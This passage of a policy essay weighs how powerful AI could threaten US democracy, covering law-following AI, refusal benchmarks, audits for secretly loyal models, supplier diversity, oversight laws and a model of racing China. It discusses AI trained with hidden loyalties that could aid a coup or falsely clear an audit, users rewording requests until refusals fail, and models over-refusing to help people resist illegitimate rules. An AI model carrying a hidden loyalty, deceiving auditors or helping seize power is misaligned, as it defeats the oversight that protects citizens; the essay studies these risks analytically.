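The historical estimate adds less than half a percentage point, and the total would still be 3% if it were zero. The 10% and the 30% are invented. Nobody can estimate them by counting past breakdowns, because no democracy has yet had an economy or army that could run without most of its citizens.

The historical record can still help identify which sources of democratic stability might survive AI. If democracies last because citizens and officials believe in them, or are used to them, those beliefs and habits could continue for a while after AI took over people's work. Przeworski and Limongi's explanation might also still apply, since a very rich elite would gain little from taking everyone else's income. However, their argument assumes that people who fight for a dictatorship lose a lot in the fighting. An AI force that could seize power quickly would greatly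 reduce those losses, and some people want power for reasons other than money.

Another explanation for why democracies last seems less likely to hold with AI. Treisman cites research suggesting that educated, well-connected populations protect democracy because they are harder to control and can monitor their leaders. AI surveillance could make them easier to control, though AI could also help them monitor their leaders.

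States have existed for about 5,000 years, and almost none were democracies until the last two centuries, as AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel notes in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Treisman is reassured that the share of democracies is close to its highest level ever, whereas Garfinkel takes democracy's short history as a sign that it depends on unusual conditions, probably connected with industrialization. Industrial economies made workers more valuable and better able to organize. If automation took that leverage away, countries might return to the undemocratic governments that were normal before.

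One weakness of Garfinkel's argument is that nobody knows how much of democracy's spread industrialization explains. Ideas about equality spread in the same period, as did British and American influence. Industrial dictatorships such as the Soviet Union also lasted for decades. His long view gives good reason to expect change eventually, but little indication of how fast a particular democracy would change.

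The end of conscription partly tested whether democracy survives when governments need their citizens less. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from people it no longer needed to fight. So democracy can survive citizens losing one source of leverage. But both governments still needed those people's work and taxes, and their volunteer soldiers could still refuse an illegal order.

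## What could keep AI under democratic control?

A soldier can refuse an illegal order. If AI replaces the soldier, its makers could try to build it to refuse such orders too, and outsiders could check whether they had done so. In December 2026, most such safeguards were still proposals, or promises that companies could withdraw.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The main proposal, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), is that companies should design AI agents to obey human laws. These agents are systems that do computer-based work as competently as human experts. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review of the idea, an agent should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the person it works for.

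*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the government should verify that AI agents obey the law, even when an official tells them not to, before it entrusts them with power. An accountant who falsifies the books on her boss's orders breaks the law herself, so she has a reason to refuse. An AI agent has no such reason unless its makers supply one. Verification would be the most direct answer to singular loyalty, meaning AI that is loyal to one leader, because a president could not get a force that obeys illegal orders just by buying machines.

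Congress has not required AI systems to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. The closest thing in use is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its own product, Claude, to behave and which Anthropic uses in training. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it through a fair process, whether anyone can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, calls the document's treatment of conscientious objection its most striking part.

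But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialized models do not fully fit it. A military version could have different rules. Askell and colleagues also write that Claude may refuse to take part in work it objects to, but should not sabotage the work or try to prevent its own retraining. This limit is sensible while nobody can be sure that an AI system's judgment is sound, because a system that resisted correction would be dangerous if it was wrong. But the limit also means that whoever controls the training can remove the refusals.

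Anthropic can also rewrite Claude's constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz points out that the US Constitution is powerful partly because it is hard to amend, but he thinks it is far too early to make Anthropic's as hard to change. A writer in Lawfare objects to calling the document a constitution, because a constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and Anthropic wrote this one mainly for Claude to read.

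### How models respond to requests for power

Researchers have started to test whether AI models help people take power. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 576 requests for help taking power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They also sent 192 requests that models tend to refuse for reasons unrelated to power.

| What the user wanted | Average share refused |
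|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something else that models tend to refuse | 20.3% |

The models became more cautious as the stakes rose, which is encouraging, but they still gave at least some help with most requests to take power from a society. One model refused 1% of the power requests on average and another refused 35%, so a plotter could choose one that refuses less often.

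The requests named no method, so they did not test whether models refuse unlawful orders. Taking power from someone can be legitimate, as when a firm wins a license that a competitor holds. A model that refused everything would be useless. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and sent each request only once, so the results are weak evidence of how models would behave in a long conversation with a determined user. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of refusal, four attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but people can reword a request until it works.

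The models that refused the most power-related requests also tended to refuse the most requests of other kinds. The test may therefore have largely measured general caution, which is a poor substitute for the ability to recognize a coup.

Caution in AI models can even help an illegitimate authority. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tests what models do when users want to get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In 19,430 such evaluations, the models gave usable advice only 24.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% in the control cases. When the body that made the rule had no right to make it, they still helped in only 32.9% of cases. Such a model might well have refused to tell a South Korean lawmaker how to get past the police line during Yoon's martial law.

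AI that always obeyed the law could still help undermine democracy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed or scale. A tax agency could audit a president's critics without breaking the law in any single case. O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) accepts that clever AI will be good at finding loopholes, which a law-following system could exploit because they are legal by definition. Law-following AI would therefore protect better against a president who sends troops into the legislature than against one who dismantles democracy through legal steps.

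### Audits for secret loyalties

A company could publish an admirable constitution for its AI and still train it to have a secret loyalty. Forethought recommends alignment audits, in which investigators look for hidden objectives in a model that seems to behave well.

There is some evidence that auditors can find hidden objectives in AI models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only the access that ordinary customers have, and failed. But human researchers hid that objective, and nobody knows whether auditors could find one hidden by a more capable AI.

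Forethought wants auditors to see the training code and the record of every change to it as well, because inserting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that leave traces there. To make loyalties harder to insert, it also recommends that different teams control different stages of development, so that no executive could direct the whole process. Staff would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code computed from its weights, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If the model's fingerprint later differed from the recorded one, they would know that someone had altered the model. This check would not detect a loyalty inserted before staff recorded the fingerprint.

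In December 2026 no law required audits like these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun to work with outside evaluators who had access similar to its employees', and that a voluntary White House accord encouraged other companies to take similar steps. Amodei wants Congress to require tests covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. Secret loyalties might count among those other risks, but he does not name them, and evaluators usually find only the problems they have been told to look for.

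An audit could also fail if the auditors used AI from the company they were examining, because that AI could have the same hidden loyalty as the systems being audited and falsely report that it found no problems.

### Several suppliers

Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent companies, whose systems could monitor one another. The Pentagon already has contracts with more than one AI company. In August 2025, the US government also launched USAi, a platform that lets its employees try models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*.

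Dividing military contracts among several companies may not be enough to prevent a coup. Suppose three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, and one company's robots were secretly loyal to its chief executive. Davidson estimates that even a tenth of the robots might be enough for a coup if the rest stood aside. The other robots would have to recognize the coup and resist it, which is much harder to design for than having them do nothing. Another option is to require two companies' systems to approve any use of force inside the country. This would be slower, but both systems would have to fail at once for the safeguard to fail.

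Having several suppliers makes a secret loyalty in one company's AI less dangerous, but it also helps a president who wants AI that is loyal only to the president. The president can drop any company whose AI refuses orders, much as the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. Competition would be much safer if every supplier had to meet the same legal limits.

### Strong AI for Congress, the courts and the opposition

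A president with superhuman legal and political advice would have a large advantage over opponents without it. Forethought would share AI differently depending on what it can do:

- Abilities useful for strategy should be widely available, and at least open to all political parties and to auditors if public release would be dangerous.
- Hacking abilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching how they use them.
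- Military abilities should stay restricted, but more than one part of government should oversee them.

Congress would need people who could use such tools. It had technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. O'Keefe proposes a successor called the Congressional AI Research Office. Most of its experts would work for either the majority or the minority party, as congressional committee staff do, so the opposition would have advisers it trusted even after losing an election. He does not want Congress to depend on the executive's AI testing center for information.

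Even with access to the same model, an agency that could afford to run a million copies would have a great advantage over a committee that could afford a thousand. Legislators would also need computers that neither the president nor the company could monitor, since their questions to the model would reveal their plans.

Safety measures can make access less equal. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause protects the public from hackers, but the company also keeps its strongest models to itself for longer. If legislators, auditors and some rival researchers could use the unreleased models under supervision, the company could delay public release without being the only one with access.

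### Overseers and whistleblowers

Auditors and legislators cannot check a classified project without permission to see it. O'Keefe would give his proposed congressional office secure computers and staff with security clearances to examine secret systems. Members of Congress can see classified information because of their position, but their staff need clearances, which the executive branch grants. In March 2025 President Trump withdrew clearances from several political opponents and former officials. A president could try something similar with congressional staff whose oversight was inconvenient, so Congress would have to protect their access by law.

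When official oversight fails, insiders may be the only source of information. Forethought calls for giving whistleblowers secure ways to report and protection from retaliation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. But the law defines those risks mainly by deaths and property damage, so an employee who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might not be covered.

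Since 1998, intelligence employees have had a legal route for sending complaints to Congress. They can take an urgent complaint to their inspector general, and if it seems credible, their agency's head is supposed to send it to the intelligence committees within a week. In August 2019, an employee used this route to report that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, his likely opponent in the next election. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint, but the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed, and the House committee's chairman subpoenaed it. Congress received it more than six weeks after the employee filed it. The House impeached Trump that December, and Trump later dismissed the inspector general. The route worked, but it depended on an inspector general who was willing to alert Congress when the director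 would not.

Forethought suggests that in a project with few human staff, the AI itself could alert independent people if someone asked it to help with a coup. But for now, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing, because Claude's judgment may not be good enough. False alarms would also be a problem. If government AI handled 10 million requests a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, overseers would receive 100 false reports a day and could easily miss a genuine one.

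### Who should be able to stop a dangerous model?

Laws could make many of these voluntary measures mandatory, but the laws that would restrain AI companies most would also give the executive more power. An official who can block a dangerous model can also block a safe one because its maker refused to help with surveillance, or quickly approve a friendly company's model. Companies have good reason to fear this after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in February 2026.

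Four proposals from 2026 handle the problem differently:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Nobody outside the company, since its independent evaluator could not block deployment | – |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked it to | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
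| Amodei's plan, November | The government | An unacceptable risk to the public, after a set administrative process |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Congress, through a ban passed in advance | The system is superintelligent or has certain traits that might lead to superintelligence |

The first row comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which contrasts OpenAI's proposal with a framework Anthropic published eight days later. Under Anthropic's framework, the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests, much as it does with unsafe aircraft.

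Amodei's November plan would give the government the most discretion. It would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally, not just from selling it, which matters because the most dangerous misuse might happen before any release. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, so officials would know it existed. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, which would give auditors and legislators time to react. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, and Parekh says the company considers this an experiment.

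Amodei recognizes the danger of abuse and wants a well-defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But an agency would probably run the process, and after the *Slaughter* ruling a president may be able to dismiss the agency's leaders.

The October draft has the opposite weakness. It would protect companies well from a vindictive president, but it would make even a justified block hard to get. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public, but the bill does not tell it to consider the harm from not blocking the model. According to *Anthropic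 Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the evaluators would need no license, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The draft would also do little about power grabs, because it covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive would still be under the developer's control, so the government might have no grounds to act until the model launched an attack.

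Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would remove a check that does not depend on the president. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the wording. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause, a position Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

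A compromise between Amodei's plan and the draft seems possible. The government could block a model at once, but it would have to tell Congress why, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it. Surveillance law already has a similar rule. The attorney general can authorize an emergency intelligence wiretap but has to apply to the secret court within seven days. Judge Lin needed only 17 days to block the measures against Anthropic, so a month should often be enough for a first ruling.

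Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). If the ban worked, neither a president nor a company could use superintelligence to seize power. But a department under the president would have to enforce it, with wide powers to inspect private companies. A president might also break the ban with a secret government project, and the companies best able to notice would already have stopped similar work.

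### Requiring Congress to approve the government's own AI

Amodei's five principles apply only to companies. They do not restrict how the executive uses AI, so a president could obey every one of them while building an AI police force. O'Keefe's proposal fills that gap. Congress would ban advanced AI from the government functions that are easiest to abuse, perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. The president could then ask for an exception:

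1. An agency develops and tests a system, which it may do without approval.
2. The president sends Congress a detailed description of the system, its safeguards, its test results, and who may use it for what.
3. Congress negotiates changes and votes on an ordinary law that allows this particular use.
4. The approval can expire on a set date, or become void if the agency breaks the conditions.

O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. When thousands of people did a department's work, it made sense to examine only the person at the top. If one AI system did most of that work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head. Legislators could also judge a particular system's character, as they judge a nominee's, without writing a general definition of good character into law.

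The largest advantage of O'Keefe's plan is that it changes what happens when Congress does nothing. Today a president who wants to use AI for domestic surveillance can usually go ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop it, and if the president vetoes that law, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Under the plan, the president would need a majority in both houses before starting.

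The ban would first have to survive a veto. The new Democratic majorities would need votes from roughly 40 House Republicans and a dozen Republican senators to override one. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. Congress could attach the ban to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defense authorization.

Enforcement would be another weak point. Officials and companies that deliberately broke the ban would face criminal penalties, but the president's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon them. A friendly majority in Congress might also approve whatever the White House sent. Congress would have done roughly that in 2025, judging by how little the majority investigated. O'Keefe admits that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, but he thinks an automated executive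 without closer oversight would be disastrous.

### A joint international project

All these safeguards depend on American institutions, and one president might weaken several of them at once. A joint project with other democracies could put some control beyond any president's reach. Forethought mentions formal agreements like the Quebec Agreement, or support for AI development and chip production in several countries.

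A rule that several governments must approve any dangerous use of the AI could help a lot. Suppose five countries took part and any use of the system at home needed the consent of three. If each country had an independent 10% chance of falling under a leader willing to abuse the system, the chance of at least three having such leaders would be less than 1%. But the risks are not independent, because democracies influence one another and often decline together. The calculation also assumes that the other four countries could stop the fifth from acting alone.

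A joint AI project with allies probably would not keep AI under democratic control if its data centers were in the United States. An American president could send troops to take them over, and the allies could do little except protest. Allies might also give up a veto over the project, as Britain did with the atomic bomb. It gave up its veto in January 1948, less than five years after getting it, when it depended on American help. Putting essential parts of the system in different countries would make it harder for one country to take over, but it would also slow the project down and give spies more places to attack.

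The partners would also have to agree on how to share control. Intelsat, the satellite organization Hadshar cites as a precedent, suggests that a dominant country can accept a smaller role over time. An American company held about 61% of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964, and the permanent rules that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. But communications satellites could not be used to overthrow a government, so the United States gave up much less than it would by sharing control of superintelligence.

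In some ways, voters would have less control over a joint project than a national one. They could not elect the people who ran it, and each government could blame the others for unpopular decisions. If the project were the only one in the world, whoever took it over would have no rivals. The members would also need a rule for suspending a country that stopped being democratic. Hungary stayed in the European Union throughout Orbán's 16 years in power.

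The hardest question is how to deal with China. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, with inspections first and American disarmament later. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and the American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might prevent an accident from becoming a war, but it gives neither country any control over how the other governs its people.

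America's allies already have some leverage without a treaty. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Together they could refuse to supply a US government that had stopped being democratic. They would have to act early, though, because a government that already had enough chips could run its AI for years without buying more.

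## How should doubt about the winner change the case for racing?

Most of the safeguards that might keep AI under democratic control are still proposals, and AI developers expect very powerful systems within about two years. So anyone who wants the United States to race has to allow for the chance that it will win and then stop being a democracy. How much that chance weakens the case for racing depends mostly on whether racing increases it.

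### A simple model

Suppose that either a democracy or an autocracy will end up with the most powerful AI, unless a catastrophe comes first, such as a nuclear war or AI that escapes human control. A democratic outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. An autocratic outcome is worth a, which lies somewhere in between, whether a foreign autocracy wins or the winning democracy turns into an autocracy. The model also needs three probabilities:

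- p is the chance that the democracy wins.
- q is the chance that it stays democratic after winning.
- d is the chance of a catastrophe.

If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is democratic with probability p × q and autocratic otherwise. The expected value is therefore:

(1 − d) × (a + pq(1 − a))

The numbers in this table are only illustrative, with a set at 0.2:

| Choice | p | q | d | Expected value |
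|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.494 |
| Race, with no effect on democracy at home | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.583 |
| Race, and weaken democracy at home | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.432 |

In the last row, pq is 0.35, so the bracket comes to 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the 10% chance of catastrophe reduces this to 0.432. Racing is better than holding back if it leaves q at 0.8 and worse if it cuts q to 0.5. The two choices are equally good if racing cuts q to about 0.62.

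Doubt about the winner is an argument against racing mainly if racing makes the winner less democratic. General doubt about American democracy matters much less. Suppose q is 0.5 whatever the United States does. Racing is still worth 0.432, but the value of holding back falls to 0.380, because restraint makes a democratic victory less likely and no longer protects democracy at home. With the other numbers unchanged, racing would stay ahead unless q fell below about 0.08. So someone can accept that American democracy declined sharply in 2025 and still, without contradiction, want the United States to race.

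There are good reasons to think racing would lower q, since a government in a hurry is more likely to work in secret, automate its armed forces quickly and dismiss warnings about coups. But holding back might also endanger democracy. If Americans thought China was about to overtake them, they might accept emergency powers they would otherwise reject. If that lowered q to 0.6 for a country that held back, holding back would be worth 0.418, slightly less than racing with q at 0.5.

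To be worthwhile, racing also has to make victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would help much, because a rival could steal the leading model. In 2025 they put AI companies at about the second or third of five levels of cybersecurity, and only the fifth would keep out a determined operation by a major state. If racing raised p only from 0.5 to 0.54, it would be the worse choice even if it had no effect on q.

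Racing could also increase the chance of catastrophe by more than the table assumes. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and teaching AI to do what its makers intend would directly address only one. With q unchanged, racing becomes worse than holding back once d reaches about 24%. Some people who work on AI safety think the risk is at least that high, and for them doubt about American democracy is a secondary reason not to race.

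### Arming democracies within limits

Amodei shares much of this doubt. His list of possible abusers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) includes democracies and companies like his own. He still wants democracies to be ahead because he thinks nothing else could match an autocracy that had powerful AI. He compares them to an immune system, which people need to fight disease even though it sometimes attacks the body.

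His solution is for democracies to win the race but limit what the winner may do, so that it stays democratic. He thinks they should use AI for defense in every way that does not make them more like their enemies. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy are harder cases, because a democracy might need them to defend itself. His main worry about these systems is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee them. He would support new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

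This position is weak on timing, because the United States can build military AI now, while the limits depend on laws that Congress has not passed. A month after the essay appeared, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on these uses and quickly found another supplier. This suggests that AI companies can raise p fairly reliably but have little control over q.

Amodei also considers a balance of power, in which several countries have equally good AI. None could conquer the others, but each government could still repress its own people, who would have no AI of comparable strength. He has in mind a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, divided among rival dictatorships. This is a good reason not to treat a tie as a good outcome. But it applies to the United States too, which could lose its democracy even if no country won the race.

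He wants democracies to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he considers perhaps the most important measure. China is several years behind in making such chips in large numbers. In the model, slowing China down could raise p without the United States having to speed up its own development. If p rose to 0.65 while q and d stayed at 0.8 and 0.05, the expected value would be 0.585, about the same as in the best case for racing.

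This calculation omits the risk that China will see chip controls as proof that the United States wants to dominate it, and will speed up its own program in response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also points out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the United States develops AI as fast as possible while selling China the chips to catch up, it accepts most of the danger of a race and gets a smaller lead.

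### Is the race a trust dilemma?

The model treats China's behavior as fixed, but each country's choice affects the other's. Advocates of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman reject that assumption, although they agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China if the United States remained democratic.

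A government might race even though it knew the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which American officials consider as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would take the 10% risk.

That calculation leaves out the risk to American democracy if the project succeeds. Suppose Americans also thought that losing their own democracy would be as bad as Chinese domination. Building superintelligence would then be no safer than holding back if there were an 11% chance that a project that kept control of its AI would end American democracy, since 10% + 90% × 11% is about 20%. Many people would not rate those outcomes equally, but the example shows that a small doubt about the winner can change a close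 decision.

Katzke and Futerman think the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power make the race a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country would rather have both hold back than win alone, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Each should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

The table they print does not seem to match this description. By the usual convention, the first number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the row. Read that way, these are the payoffs to the United States:

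| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| As printed: the United States holds back | 10 | 2 |
| As printed: the United States races | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected: the United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Corrected: the United States races | 2 | 1 |

With the printed numbers, the United States does better by holding back, whatever China does, since 10 is more than 0 and 2 is more than 1. It would therefore not need to trust China. But according to the text, racing is the best response to a rival that races, and swapping the 2 and the 0 produces that game. The error doesn't affect the argument and is probably one of layout, because the printed table would be correct if the first number in each cell belonged to the player choosing the column.

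The corrected numbers also show how much trust the countries would need. If r is the probability that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10r from holding back and 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r from racing. Holding back is better when r is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work without being perfect.

But the low threshold comes from valuing mutual restraint at 10. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reach a trust dilemma, and they value mutual restraint at 5, winning alone at 3, a race by both at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With those payoffs, the United States would need to be at least one-third confident that China would also hold back. They warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so neither threshold estimates how good inspections would have to be.

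They start from the prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps. First, they lower the value of a race by both sides from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, but each side is still better off racing if the other holds back. Next, they lower the value of winning alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, so winning alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last step, when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation brings its own benefits. A reader who doubts that the United States and China could cooperate usefully on AI has no reason to accept that step.

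Doubt about the winner can also lead to the same result. Suppose that winning alone is worth 4 to Americans if their democracy survives and nothing if it doesn't, and that mutual restraint is worth 3. If we treat these numbers as amounts and not just rankings, Americans should prefer mutual restraint when victory leaves less than a 75% chance that their democracy survives. This holds even if superintelligence would give them complete military dominance, as long as restraint protects democracy at home.

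The same doubt is also a reason to expect less cooperation. A president or chief executive who would personally control superintelligence might value winning alone much more than the public does. Voters would then have the most to gain from mutual restraint, while the people negotiating it would have a private reason to let it fail.

### What if China races anyway?

If China is certain to race, many of the dangers of a race exist whatever the United States does, and American restraint mainly makes a Chinese victory more likely. This is the best argument for racing in a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case. They think nobody can be certain that a rival will race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

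Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that characterized the nuclear arms race. In public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to get there first, but a government would try to hide a serious superintelligence project. Still, it would be a terrible mistake to start a race to beat a country that was not racing.

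They also name three dangers of a race: losing it, causing a war and losing control of AI. They don't include the loss of democracy in the winning country, although they mention that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators". Their argument is therefore useful to people who trust American institutions. In the model, it concerns p and d and would still hold if q were 1.

An agreement would have to be checkable. Arms control is hard because inspections that reveal enough to reassure a rival often also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expected in 2024 that superintelligence would be an easier case, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see and would play no part in the economy until someone had built it. This looks too optimistic now that leading companies use their commercial models to do AI research. An inspector could count a company's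 data centers and still not know whether it was using them to serve customers or to automate the development of its next model.

Countries could also threaten to sabotage each other's superintelligence projects, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes. This would stop both a foreign winner and a domestic dictator, because nobody would finish building superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether such threats would be wise. If companies became good at resisting cyberattacks, the only credible threat left might be a missile strike on a data center, which could start a nuclear war. Better algorithms might also eventually let developers work without large data centers, leaving less to attack.

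Rivals can cooperate in some ways with almost no trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. That could lower d even if the race continued. It would change q little, because a method that makes AI obey its makers would also help a maker who wanted to seize power.

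### Would an American autocracy be better than a Chinese one?

In the analysis so far, every autocracy has had the same value, but a failed American democracy might be much better than rule by the Chinese Communist Party, or possibly worse. Tomás B. (2025) asked readers of the online forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, felt that people who wanted the United States to win were treating the answer as obvious.

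Several replies to Tomás B. defended the usual view. Erich Grunewald wrote that American voters, courts, journalists and nonprofits could influence how the government used AGI, and might stop someone from using an early version to seize power. Chinese censorship would also make the world less likely to hear about accidents there. Jackson Wagner argued that China's police state in Xinjiang is worse than anything the United States has done to its own citizens. That claim is hard to defend for all of American history, but easier for recent decades.

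Other people thought the difference was smaller than it looks:

- A commenter called sanyer argued, much like Katzke and Futerman, that American checks and balances would not survive superintelligence.
- Thane Ruthenis thought that earlier administrations would have been too bureaucratic and inert to abuse sudden power, but that the current one is much more willing to push limits.
- A commenter called Ben worried that Americans regard their values as right for everyone, so an American superintelligence might be more likely to impose one system on the world.
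- Vladimir Nesov expected much the same result whoever built superintelligence, because neither country knows how to build it safely.

Nesov's objection is about d, because if nobody can control superintelligence, its owner's politics hardly matter. Ben's point is harder to assess. The United States has intervened abroad far more than China in recent decades, but it has also had far more power to do so, and nobody knows how China would behave if it faced no rival.

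The best reason for foreigners to prefer the United States, which also came up in the debate, is that Americans regularly replace their president. But if AGI arrives in 2028, the president in office would have months to use it before the next one took over. Foreigners also have no vote in either country. A superpower can be fully democratic at home and still treat people abroad badly, so a democracy's victory may be worth less than 1 to most of the world.

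Some people care less about the form of government than about how well people would live. One response to *Why Should I Assume* suggested that China might share the wealth from AI more equally. Wagner agreed that Xi Jinping, China's leader, seems sincere about reducing inequality, but pointed to his record of repression. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from a fairly utilitarian view that some common objections to the party are less decisive in the long run than they seem. It also accepts that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. In the model, when a is above about 0.71, the extra risk of catastrophe makes racing a bad choice even if q does not fall.

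### The case for a weakened democracy

To allow for different autocracies, let b be the value of an American victory after which democracy fails, and keep a at 0.2 for a Chinese victory. The expected value becomes:

(1 − d) × (p(q + (1 − q)b) + (1 − p)a)

The other numbers are the same as before, and racing again cuts q from 0.8 to 0.5:

| Value of a failed American democracy (b) | Hold back | Race |
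|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (worse than a Chinese victory) | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 (the same) | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Once b is above about 0.48, racing is better even though it seriously damages democracy at home. People who favor racing can make a strong case that b is that high. A United States with unfair elections and a submissive Congress would probably still have opposition parties, state governments, independent newspapers and some judges willing to rule against the president. Anthropic was able to sue the government in 2026 and won in one of two courts. Chinese companies and citizens have no comparable protection, and China's voters have no way to remove the party that has ruled since 1949. Weakened democracies can also recover, as Hungary may now be doing after 16 years under Orbán.

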